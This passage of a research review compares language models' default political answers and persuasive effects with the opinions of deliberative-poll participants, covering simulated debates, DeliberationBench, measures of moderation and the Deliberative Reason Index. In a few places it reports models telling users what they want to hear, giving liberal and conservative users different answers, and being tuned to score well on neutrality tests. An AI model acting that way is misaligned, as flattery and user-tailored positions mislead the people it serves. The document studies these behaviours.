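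Hearing from other agents did make some difference in individual rooms. For GPT-6-sol, the outcomes of a debate and a monologue by the same agents differed, on average, by about a third of an agent more than the outcomes of two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the one question on which its personas were fairly evenly divided at the start, whether to protect the environment through stricter penalties or voluntary efforts.

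In GPT-6-sol's debates, the personas' starting opinions also made little difference to the outcome on six of seven questions. Groups that began unanimous for one policy, unanimous for the other, or evenly split ended with similar levels of support, favoring the policy that most personas had chosen when surveyed alone. This fits the political-lean explanation better than the informed-deliberator hypothesis, because a stable preference in the underlying model would move every group in the same direction. But good arguments for one side could have the same effect, so the result isn't decisive.

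Transcripts of the GPT-6-sol debates are little help in telling rooms where opinions changed a lot from rooms where no agent changed its mind. Two other models rated the debates for how well speakers justified their views, appealed to the common good, respected others and responded to earlier points. The rooms with no change scored at least as high on everything except appeals to the common good.

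#### Reminding agents of their position

When the researchers told each agent in the first-round prompt of the policy debates which side it was on, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. In the Shin-Kori debates, this side came from the real respondent's first answer. The final share in favour of resuming was then 43% to 54% across the models, closer to the panel's 59.2% in every case.

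That apparent progress came mostly from agents taking the side in the prompt. Among the agents that received the line, 30% to 49% had given a different answer from the real respondent's after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of those ended up on the respondent's side. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 391 people and six models. The models showed promise at predicting how people would respond to messages from their peers only when each agent had its human counterpart's initial belief. A model that starts from people's real pre-deliberation answers is likely to stay near them, and this isn't evidence about the model's own opinions.

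#### Who makes the argument

Jang and colleagues then gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's stated source. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn, 75% when no source was given, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, agents switched less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given, and in every model except Claude-Haiku-5.5, less often than when it was attributed to an expert.

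If discussion with other citizens causes much of the opinion change in real deliberative polls, as the studies cited by Fishkin and colleagues suggest, then these agents are insensitive to the part of the process that matters most. However, no human participants took the same test, and people may well discount a stranger's argument too. The label may also have acted as an instruction to stay consistent with what the agent had supposedly just said. Jang and colleagues don't claim to know which mechanism produced the result.

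Jang and colleagues' simulation had no moderators, expert presentations or question sessions, and the models failed to match the Korean panel partly because so much of the real event was missing. The models' knowledge of the real outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. All six knew which side had won, but Jang and colleagues found no real improvement when they gave the plant a fictional name.

### Default answers in the national surveys

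All the Shin-Kori agents had personas, and none of the six models has a reported answer to the reactor question without one. The persona answers can't substitute for answers given without a persona, because a persona can greatly change what a model chooses. One of the eight questions that Jang and colleagues took from national surveys asked whether the government should prioritise renewable-energy technology or recycling technology. GPT-6-sol chose renewables 100% of the time without a persona, 76% with a few demographic details and 12% with a full life story. The Korean public was split almost evenly, with 51% choosing renewables.

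Jang and colleagues report default answers only for these eight questions, from GPT-6-sol on all eight and from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-6-luna on three. GPT-6-sol's average distance from the public was 41 percentage points without a persona and about 30 with one. With personas, the other five models were 23 to 31 points from the public. GPT-6-sol's personas did no better when they received the original questionnaires, so the format of the questions wasn't the main problem. These personas were also much more alike than real people. On three environmental questions that asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way.

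The default answers are very unlikely to be close to what Koreans would think after deliberating, though they could be closer to that than to current opinion. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol's answers matched the Korean majority on four questions, differed from it on three, and split evenly on housing. To agree with the model, deliberators would have to become nearly unanimous on the four questions where it matched the majority and reverse their majority on the three where it differed.

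Support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose by 27 points in Dallas, a very large shift for a deliberative poll. As a rough calculation, if opinion on all eight Korean questions moved that far in the model's direction, the triangle inequality implies that the average gap would still be at least 41 − 27 = 14 points. No panel has deliberated on these questions, so nobody knows which way opinion would move.

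### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, rather than simulating citizens. Each person rated the proposals in one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The models were GPT-5 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), Grok 4 (xAI), Llama 4 Scout (Meta) and V3.1 (DeepSeek). Newer models have since overtaken all six.

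The researchers wanted to see what the models do by default, so their only instruction to the model in the policy chats was not to reveal its name or developer. Users were offered an editable opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. Conversations lasted 10 minutes on average, with 6.6 messages from the user. Although this was much shorter than the weekend in Dallas, 44% of participants said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the proposals from the America in One Room polls, and by 1.30 on those from Meta's forum.

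Hewitt and colleagues then compared each proposal's average shift in the chats with its shift in the original deliberative poll. Proposals whose ratings rose more in the polls also tended to rise more in the chats. The association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the Meta proposals (p = 0.01). It stayed significant when the researchers looked separately at groups defined by party and by initial attitude, although for America in One Room they could only split people by party because the other breakdowns of the poll results are unpublished. Random error in both sets of averages weakens the measured correlation, so the true one is probably stronger.

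The association was not significant in the control group, who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. But the control group had only about 85 people per topic, a third as many as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been hard to detect.

The six models had very similar effects on participants' opinions. The effects differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference disappeared after the researchers corrected for testing 12 topics. Participants also rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the responses were. GPT-5 scored significantly lower than other models on most of these ratings, but it changed opinions in much the same way.

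The choice of proposals limits what we can conclude from these results. Of the 65 proposals, 29 are about American policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 are about how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other subjects because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. The benchmark includes neither the refugee proposal nor the $15 minimum wage, which together could help distinguish a model that leans left from one that resembles an informed deliberator.

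#### Spread and the partisan gap

Disagreement decreased in the polls but not after the chats. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls, whereas after the chats it rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the Meta ones. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) and barely changed after the chats (+0.03, p = 0.71).

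The rise in spread was significant compared with zero (p < 0.01) but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07), which makes it less certain. The fall in spread in the polls also needs to be compared with controls, because Goyal and colleagues found that in Meta's 2022 forum, opinions narrowed more among people who hadn't deliberated than among those who had. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned the partisan analysis in advance, but the contrast there is clearer.

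The researchers suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, may be why the chats did not bring people together. A simpler possibility is that nobody in the chats met anyone from the other party. In a deliberative poll, people hear opponents explain themselves for hours, which is a different experience from getting even a perfect summary of their arguments from a chatbot. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

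#### The researchers' own cautions

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. They give this advice in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a blog post for the Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund the project. They don't regard a perfect correlation with the polls as the ideal. In their view, a correlation near zero or a negative one would be a warning sign, while a positive one is merely reassuring, since a model could still move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

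They also have to assume that a different random sample of citizens would have shifted in roughly the same way. This is hard to check because deliberative polls are expensive, so organisers rarely repeat one on the same questions. Hewitt and colleagues add that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, that old polls go out of date, and that all their data come from the United States. A chatbot might also sometimes do better than a deliberative poll, for example by supplying a fact that was missing from the briefing, and it would be wrong to mark it down for that. They recommend examining large disagreements one by one and being most suspicious of those that benefit the company that made the model. Such cases could easily arise with 36 proposals about chatbots.

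To test new models cheaply, the team plans to replace most human participants with simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation shows something unusual. They intend to validate the simulation against their human data first, which will be very important because simulated Koreans reproduced the Shin-Kori panel so badly.

### Does moving people like deliberation mean holding deliberated opinions?

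Chatting with these models moves people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation, but it doesn't follow that the models hold the opinions that deliberators reach, and Hewitt and colleagues don't infer this. The inference assumes that a chat pulls people towards the model's own position. A chatbot could instead change people's opinions by supplying facts and arguments, as a briefing booklet can, without having a position of its own. Most of the AI systems that Timoneda asked about abortion nearly always declined to take a side, but such a system may still change the minds of people who discuss abortion with it.

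Suppose we grant the premise in its simplest form. On every question, chatting moves the public a fraction k of the way from its pre-deliberation average, a, to the model's default answer, m. The shift caused by chatting is then k(m − a). Multiplying this by the deliberators' shift on each question and adding up the products gives

k(m − a)·(b − a) = kλ|b − a|²

by the definition of λ. If k is positive, the two sets of shifts point the same way overall whenever λ is greater than 0. (A correlation first subtracts the average shift from each list, so it could come out a little differently.) But the model is closer to the post-deliberation answers only if λ is greater than 1/2. A model with λ = 0.2 would be closer to what the public thought before deliberating, and chatting with it would still move people in the same direction as deliberation. So even with the premise in place, the result of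 Hewitt and colleagues would support a positive λ and nothing stronger.

In their results, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose slightly, which also counts against this simple version of the premise. If everyone had moved a tenth of the way towards the same answer, it would have fallen by a tenth, or 0.3 points if it started at 3. Some users may be much more persuadable than others, which could increase the spread even if the average user moved towards the model. Alternatively, the model may take different positions with different users. When DeepSeek's system answered Timoneda's abortion question at all, it gave liberal and conservative users very different answers. A model like that would push users in different directions, and its default answer to a stranger may be a poor predictor of what it tells any of them.

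It would be fairly easy to find out. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could ask the same six models for their default answers to the 65 proposals. Comparing those answers with the poll averages would give λ for each model, and comparing them with the shifts in users' opinions would show whether people had moved towards the model they talked to. The six models had similar effects on users, so if their default answers differed widely, it would be hard to maintain that people were being drawn towards the models' own opinions.

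## Whether deliberators and models are moderate

There is some evidence that deliberation makes people more moderate, and some that models give moderate answers to political questions, but the evidence is about different things that people call "moderate". It therefore doesn't establish that models answer like people who have deliberated. Finding out whether they do still requires comparing a model's answers, question by question, with surveys taken before and after deliberation.

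### Four meanings of "moderate"

At least four meanings come up in this research:

- An answer is near the midpoint of the scale, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.
- People who started with extreme answers give less extreme ones later. This is softening.
- The partisan gap shrinks, so the average Democrat and the average Republican are closer than they were.
- Someone's positions, taken together, fall between those of the parties, whatever that person thinks about any one issue.

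Only the first and last apply directly to a model's default answers. The other two describe how a group changes, whereas a single model isn't a group. The closest equivalent to softening would be a model giving a less extreme answer after reading the other side's arguments, and the closest equivalent to a partisan gap would be the difference between a model's answers to liberal users and its answers to conservative users.

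A model can be moderate in one of these ways but not the others. A model that always answers 5 is as near the midpoint as possible, but it has no extreme answers to soften. A model that rates every left-wing and right-wing proposal 10 falls between the parties overall, though none of its answers are near the midpoint. A model that drops from 10 to 9 after reading a counterargument has softened but may still be more extreme than either party.

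If a model answers 8 to liberals and 2 to conservatives, its average is a moderate 5, even though no user gets that answer. Timoneda found a smaller gap on abortion, in conversations where users first described their own views. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.

### The partisan gap in Dallas

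The best evidence that deliberation moderates people concerns the partisan gap and comes from the 2019 America in One Room poll. Fishkin and colleagues first picked out the 26 of 47 proposals on which the parties were extremely polarised. They counted a proposal as extremely polarised if at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and if most members of each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme wing.

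By the end of the weekend, the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, though the party averages in the paper's tables imply 23. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The 19 include the Trans-Pacific Partnership, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but Republicans moved from opposition to support, joining the Democrats. Compared with the changes in the control group, 20 were significant, so answering the same questions twice doesn't explain the convergence.

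People who had started at 0 or 10 became less extreme on average on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement was to be expected, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards. But the change was still significant on all 26 proposals after comparison with the control group.

Two later polls in the series seem to have had similar results. NORC's page on *America in One Room* describes a similar convergence in the 2021 climate and energy poll. *Depolarization Through Deliberation*, by Young Jee Kim, cites a report that in the 2023 poll the parties also converged on contentious proposals, such as restoring the vote to people with felony convictions.

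Fishkin and colleagues expected this because they think partisans mostly form their views without ever taking the other side's arguments seriously. They also discuss reasons to expect the opposite. Under Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", people who talk mainly with others who agree with them hear mostly one side's arguments and become more extreme. The organisers in Dallas tried to prevent this with mixed groups, balanced materials and a confidential final questionnaire, so the result is about discussions with these safeguards.

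That finding is also specific to extremely polarised proposals. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 other proposals.

#### Closer together, but not closer to the middle

A smaller partisan gap doesn't mean that either party ended up near the middle of the scale. The table gives average ratings for four of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
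|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 | 2.92 | 2.41 |
| Give every child a government-funded bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 2.96 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

On health care, Republicans moved towards the middle and Democrats stayed put, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that deliberation depolarises. On the trade agreement, both parties ended up further from 5 than they started. On the bonds, the gap between the parties roughly halved because Democrats turned against the idea while Republicans, who already disliked it, came to dislike it more.

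On the Green New Deal, the gap between the parties grew slightly, though the change could be due to chance. People at both extremes became more moderate. Democrats who had started at 10 fell to an average of 8.6, and Republicans who had started at 0 rose to an average of 0.9. The gap did not narrow because other Republicans became more opposed.

While the two parties' averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, 5, the gap between them is the sum of their distances from it, so the gap can't shrink unless at least one party moves towards the midpoint. Once both averages are on the same side, the gap doesn't show how far either is from the midpoint. The parties started on opposite sides on all 26 proposals and ended on the same side on nine. The gap shrank on all nine, but the parties' combined distance from the midpoint grew on five of them.

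A model that answered 5 to everything would fall between the two parties on all 26 proposals before deliberation, but on only 17 afterwards. By that measure, midpoint answers look more like those of a divided public that hasn't deliberated. The average for the whole Dallas sample can also move away from the midpoint, as it did on refugees.

### What happens when people just answer twice

Goyal and colleagues looked at answers from Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums without dividing people by party. They compared deliberators with controls on three measures.

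The first measure is the percentage change in variance. In the control group, variance rose on only 2 of 71 questions in 2022, by less than 1% each, and on 1 of 44 in 2023. The group's answers converged on nearly every question without any briefing or discussion, perhaps because people had reconsidered on their own after the first survey. Among deliberators, variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of the 44 in 2023.

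The effect of deliberation on convergence also differed between the two forums. On the median question, opinion converged less among deliberators than among controls in 2022, but more in 2023 (9.3% for deliberators and 5.8% for controls). Goyal and colleagues cite a review by Caluwaerts and others of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, in which about as many papers reported an increase in polarisation as a decrease.

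#### Why extreme answers soften by themselves

The second measure, softening, is the correlation between people's first answers and the change in their answers, with the sign reversed. It is positive when people who first gave high ratings tend to lower them and people who first gave low ratings tend to raise them.

Some softening comes from noise alone. Suppose a woman's view of a proposal is steady at about 8, but on a given day she might answer anything from 6 to 10. If she says 10 in the first survey, she will probably give a lower number in the second, even though her view hasn't changed. Some of the people who give extreme answers in any survey do so by chance, so as a group they tend to answer less extremely the next time.

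We can work out how much softening to expect. If answers are equally spread out in both surveys, and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then

softening = √((1 − r)/2)

If everyone answers at random both times, r is 0 and softening is about 0.71, which is also the figure Goyal and colleagues give. Median softening was 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. On the same question, softening was typically higher among deliberators than controls, by 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023. These differences are statistically significant, but Goyal and colleagues call them modest.

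Even the excess is hard to interpret, because measured softening rises whenever people's first answers predict their second answers less well. If one person moves from 9 to 5 and another from 5 to 9, the formula gives strong softening, even though the second survey has as many extreme answers as the first.

Their third measure, Kendall's rank correlation, suggests that deliberators did trade places like this. It equals the share of participant pairs in which the same person gave the higher rating in both surveys, minus the share in which the order swapped. In 2022 the median was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for controls, so about 62% of pairs kept their order among deliberators and 65% among controls. The correlation was lower for deliberators than for controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

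This is the most consistent of the three results, but it isn't about moderation. Goyal and colleagues see the reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views, since people who merely drifted towards the group's average would stay in the same order. One model's default answers can't show a similar change, because reordering requires more than one respondent.

None of this contradicts the Dallas results. Variance includes disagreement within each party, and questions about virtual reality and chatbots probably don't divide people by party as immigration does. Together, the studies support the claim that well-designed deliberation tends to shrink large partisan gaps, but not the quick argument's broader premise that it generally moves people towards the middle. Even the narrower effect may depend on meeting people from the other party, since Hewitt and colleagues found that the partisan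 gap barely changed after people talked to chatbots.

### Whether models are between the parties

People who call models moderate usually mean it in the fourth sense, that the models' positions taken together fall between those of the parties. Whether this is true depends a great deal on which questions researchers ask.

Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered to the left of parliament's centre. Eight leading models then voted on the 48 referendums, and most of them agreed best with parties in the centre and centre-right. These eight agreed with the left-wing SP 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

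Each referendum vote was a yes or a no, so a model can look centrist only across many votes. A model that votes no on almost everything can look centrist without weighing either side's case, because it will side with the left on some proposals and with the right on others. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote.

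Barmettler calls this aversion to change and suggests it may help explain why the two tests disagree. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so any model that becomes more cautious when it sees a specific bill will seem to move towards the centre. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so voting no on everything can't be why they looked centrist.

How moderate models look also depends on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters. The models looked fairly moderate on the main left-right dimension when compared with members of Congress. But when compared with 60,000 voters who answered 46 policy questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.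 The researchers told the models to pretend to be a voter, legislator or judge, but removing that instruction changed the survey answers about as much as rewording it did.

Research on moderate voters distinguishes between those with centrist opinions, those with no opinions, and those with strong opinions that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and find that the models' strong opinions often cancel out. Mistral Large's positions, for example, were liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

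However, the models' conservative and liberal answers were far from cancelling out completely, and on these survey questions the models were more one-sided than the typical American voter. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The median voter's variance was 0.79 and the average model's was 0.60, about the same as a strong partisan's. With this scoring, variance is 1 minus the square of the average score, so 0.79 means that about 73% of a respondent's answers are on one side, and 0.60 means about 82%.

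Models with similar average leans can also behave differently in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues sent 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT to other models, and had three models judge the replies. The results cover the 883 questions on which all three judges gave valid verdicts. The share of replies judged liberal exceeded the share judged conservative by 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT replies, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. But the judges called 81% of the ChatGPT replies neutral and only 66% of Grok's. Grok gave more liberal replies and more conservative ones, which partly cancelled out in the average.

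### Training models to be even-handed

Developers have commercial and political reasons to make models sound moderate. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), companies responded by tuning their models to do well on various tests of neutrality. These tests rarely reward moderate opinions.

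Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one such effort. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that fit a list of character traits. One trait is discussing different perspectives on subjects like abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Another is answering in a way that wouldn't let anyone identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Before each conversation on its own website, Anthropic also instructs Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions.

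To check the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as asking for essays defending each party's health-care policy. A grader model then compared the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These scores measure symmetry between the replies, so a model that wrote two equally fierce essays could score very well. They don't measure where a model would place itself on a scale from 0 to 10.

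OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) goes further and counts a stated opinion as a fault. A grader model checks replies to about 500 prompts for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and declining to engage with a political question without good reason. The ideal reply therefore discusses the issue fully and takes no side. That may well be a good way for a chatbot to treat its users, but a model that always replied this way would have no default answers to compare with a deliberative poll.

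Models fall short of this ideal, some by a long way. Timoneda's results came from a later OpenAI model than the ones in this evaluation, and GPT-5.5 took a position in over 90% of its answers about abortion.

### Is a hedge an opinion?

Researchers disagree about how to classify a reply that carefully sets out both sides of a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, without taking a position. Timoneda counts it as a refusal. The scoring instructions in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) give "neutral or ambivalent" replies a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and reserve "refusal" for replies that don't engage with the topic. Under Anthropic's test, the same reply could count as engaging well with the question.

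These choices can change the results substantially. Timoneda recorded refusals in 92% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers on abortion, while Anthropic reported refusal rates of 3% to 5% for two earlier Claude models. The two used different models and prompts, and they also defined refusal differently. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined texts that models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues and found that on 77 of them, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent. Depending on the definition, a reader could take that as a great deal of moderation or as very few opinions.

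Excluding hedged answers doesn't solve the problem. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resent a prompt up to five more times if the model refused or gave no usable rating, and excluded only the prompts that kept failing. Repeated asking gets answers, but it may be measuring how easily the model gives in.

In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and repeated the instruction to choose an option whenever one declined. Most answered after one or two reminders, and the mainstream ones generally leaned left, so their initial refusals did not reflect centrist views. Gemini kept refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused too, and when it did choose, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had regularly answered.

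One quiz question asked for a rating of each party from 0 to 100, and nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. The Dallas participants answered a similar question. After deliberating, Democrats rated Republicans at 33, a large improvement from 19, but they still rated their own party 41 points higher, at 74. The chatbots' equal ratings of the two parties don't look like those of people whose opinion of the other party has improved.

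#### How to tell the difference

If a model's hedges expressed a settled moderate view, it should stay near the middle with every kind of user, even when pressed for a direct answer. Timoneda's results on abortion mostly conflict with this. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma, an open model from Google, refused all 900 times when asked directly, but its earlier replies to strongly liberal users in the same conversations had leaned liberal, reaching 7.0 out of 10 before returning to the middle.

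Timoneda also asked the same six systems whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and they all tended to agree with whatever the user had said. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics reflects a policy rather than an inability to take sides. This fits the character traits that Anthropic describes, which call for Claude to keep its opinions to itself but don't require those opinions to be moderate.

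A hedged answer can still be an opinion. Timoneda scores "I think both sides have real merit" as a position because the model presents it as its own view, and a thoughtful person might say the same after a weekend of discussion.

Deliberative polls often offer "no opinion" or "don't know" as well as the midpoint, so they can distinguish choosing the middle from abstaining. Researchers should therefore give models the same options as the participants had, and count midpoint answers separately from abstentions. In the polls that Goyal and colleagues examined, participants chose "no opinion" fairly rarely before deliberation and even less often afterwards. A model that chose it for most questions would differ from those participants at both stages, and more so after they had deliberated.

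## Whether models' agreement is like the agreement deliberators reach

Copies of a language model tend to agree with one another, and people often agree more after they deliberate, but the models' agreement may not be the kind of consensus that deliberators work towards. "Consensus" can mean at least three things, and there is good evidence for only one of them in models.

Models' agreement is low dispersion, which means that a group's answers are close together. Convergence requires people to start apart and end up closer. Ten people who all favour a new road before and after a meeting have low dispersion, but they haven't converged.

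Many theorists of deliberation care more about meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations support which policies, than about agreement on the policy itself. Two neighbours have meta-consensus if they disagree about whether to pave a track through a rainforest but agree that the decision depends on how much harm to a nearby reef is worth accepting for quicker travel.

### How to measure meta-consensus

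In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure this. Participants first say how much they agree with 20 to 40 statements about the issue. In a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, one statement was that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and another was that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas. Participants then rank a short list of policies. The Queensland jury ranked five, from paving the track to closing it and restoring the land.

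The next step is to calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their rankings of the policies. Each correlation is 1 if the two people put everything in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If people's policy rankings follow from their considerations in a way the group shares, each pair should agree about policies about as much as they agree about considerations.

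The DRI is based on the gap between the two correlations:

DRI = 1 − (2/number of pairs) × (sum of the gaps, ignoring signs)

Here is an invented example with three people:

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Carl | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. Carl's ranking of the policies has almost nothing in common with the others', but this barely lowers the score because he doesn't share their considerations either.

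Each person also has an individual DRI, calculated in the same way but from only the pairs that include them. Ana's is 0.7, Ben's is 0.6 and Carl's is 0.5. The group's DRI is the average of these, as Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) also note in *deliberr*, their software package for this kind of analysis.

A group can get a high DRI for reasons that have little to do with deliberation. If everyone gives identical answers, every correlation is 1, every gap is 0, and the DRI is 1. A group split into two camps that give exactly opposite answers to everything also scores 1, because any two members either agree completely or disagree completely, so every gap is still 0. Either group could therefore score higher than one that had deliberated thoughtfully.

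People who answered at random would score above zero on the DRI, averaging about 0.1 with 30 statements and five policies, and about 0.4 with ten policies. The score rises with more policies because chance correlations between longer rankings tend to be closer to 0, which makes the gaps smaller. Comparing DRI scores is therefore safest between groups that answered the same questionnaire. The *deliberr* package includes a test of whether a group's score is higher than chance would produce. It also offers an original and an adjusted formula, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

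### What deliberation does to the index

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI before and after 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in 16 of them. Taking part raised it by 0.113 on average, which they consider substantial because most scores fall between 0 and 1. In an extreme case, the Queensland jury's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members had shared many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from environmental and development campaigners had divided them over what to do. After deliberating, they agreed about as much on policies as on considerations.

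The increase doesn't seem to come from answering the questionnaire twice. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, a control group that only answered the questionnaire twice showed no improvement, while both groups that deliberated improved substantially.

Conformity is harder to rule out. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that if people went along with the group's favourite policy, they would agree more on policies without agreeing more on considerations, and the DRI would fall. But the Queensland jurors started out agreeing more on considerations than on policies, so going along with a favourite policy would have closed the gap and raised the DRI. Two of their other points are more persuasive: people answered in private, and the gaps also shrank for pairs who continued to disagree about both considerations and policies.

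These forums averaged 38 participants each, making them much smaller than the deliberative polls that researchers have used with models. The analysis uses answers from 387 of the 722 participants. Many such forums also work towards a joint recommendation, which deliberative polls avoid. The DRI may well rise in deliberative polls too, but this evidence doesn't establish that it does.

### Scoring one model against a human panel

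A single model can have an individual DRI but not a group DRI. The obvious way to calculate the individual DRI is to treat the model as an extra participant, pair it with each human in turn, and average the gaps across the pairs.

In 2025, Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the DRI questionnaires from 24 deliberation cases to 54 models. Maurice Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that they compared each model's answers with the human answers from the same case, which suggests they used something like this method. The 526 human responses were all from after deliberation. The average DRI was 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the humans, who scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

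If a model's score comes from pairing it with the people on a panel, a low score shows that the model links considerations to policies differently from them, not that its own views are incoherent. For example, a model might share most of a juror's worries about the reef and still rank paving the track first.

The models also varied a lot around their average. Humans consistently outscored 23 of the 54 models, and the other 31 were on a par with humans on average across the cases. The better models weren't reliably the larger or newer ones, or the ones trained to reason at length before answering. The finding that 31 models were on a par with humans is weak, because a real difference could easily go undetected with only 24 cases. Still, the averages don't show that models in general can't match deliberators on this measure.

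Veri and Niemeyer reach a more pessimistic conclusion in a conference abstract, *Triage Against the Machine*. They applied the DRI to the regulation of human genome editing and concluded that AI handled specific points well but fell far short of human deliberators at bringing all the relevant considerations together.

#### Nearer to people before or after deliberation?

People score lower on the DRI before deliberating than after, so a comparison with post-deliberation answers alone can't show whether a model is more like people before or after deliberation. If deliberation raised the DRI in these 24 cases by the 0.113 that Niemeyer and colleagues found, the human average beforehand was roughly 0.34 − 0.11 = 0.23. The average model, at 0.18, would then score below people who hadn't deliberated, while the models on a par with humans would be closer to people who had.

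This estimate mixes results from two sets of forums, and those results may have been calculated with different versions of the formula. The figures also measure different things, since 0.23 is how well people fitted with one another before deliberation and 0.18 is how well models fitted with people who had already deliberated.

A better comparison should now be possible, because the *deliberr* package contains human answers from before and after 24 deliberation cases, apparently the same 24. For each case, a researcher could score a model against the participants' post-deliberation answers, then score each participant's *pre-deliberation* answers against everyone else's post-deliberation answers. A model that scored better than the participants' pre-deliberation answers would fit in with the deliberated panel better than a citizen who had not yet deliberated.

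The package can query a model with or without a role (the manual's example is a surfer who likes the ocean), so the researcher could use the model's default answers. The result would complement the position coefficient, λ, but couldn't replace it. A model could link considerations to policies just as the deliberators did and still favour a policy most of them rejected, because it gave more weight to different considerations.

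### When models deliberate with one another

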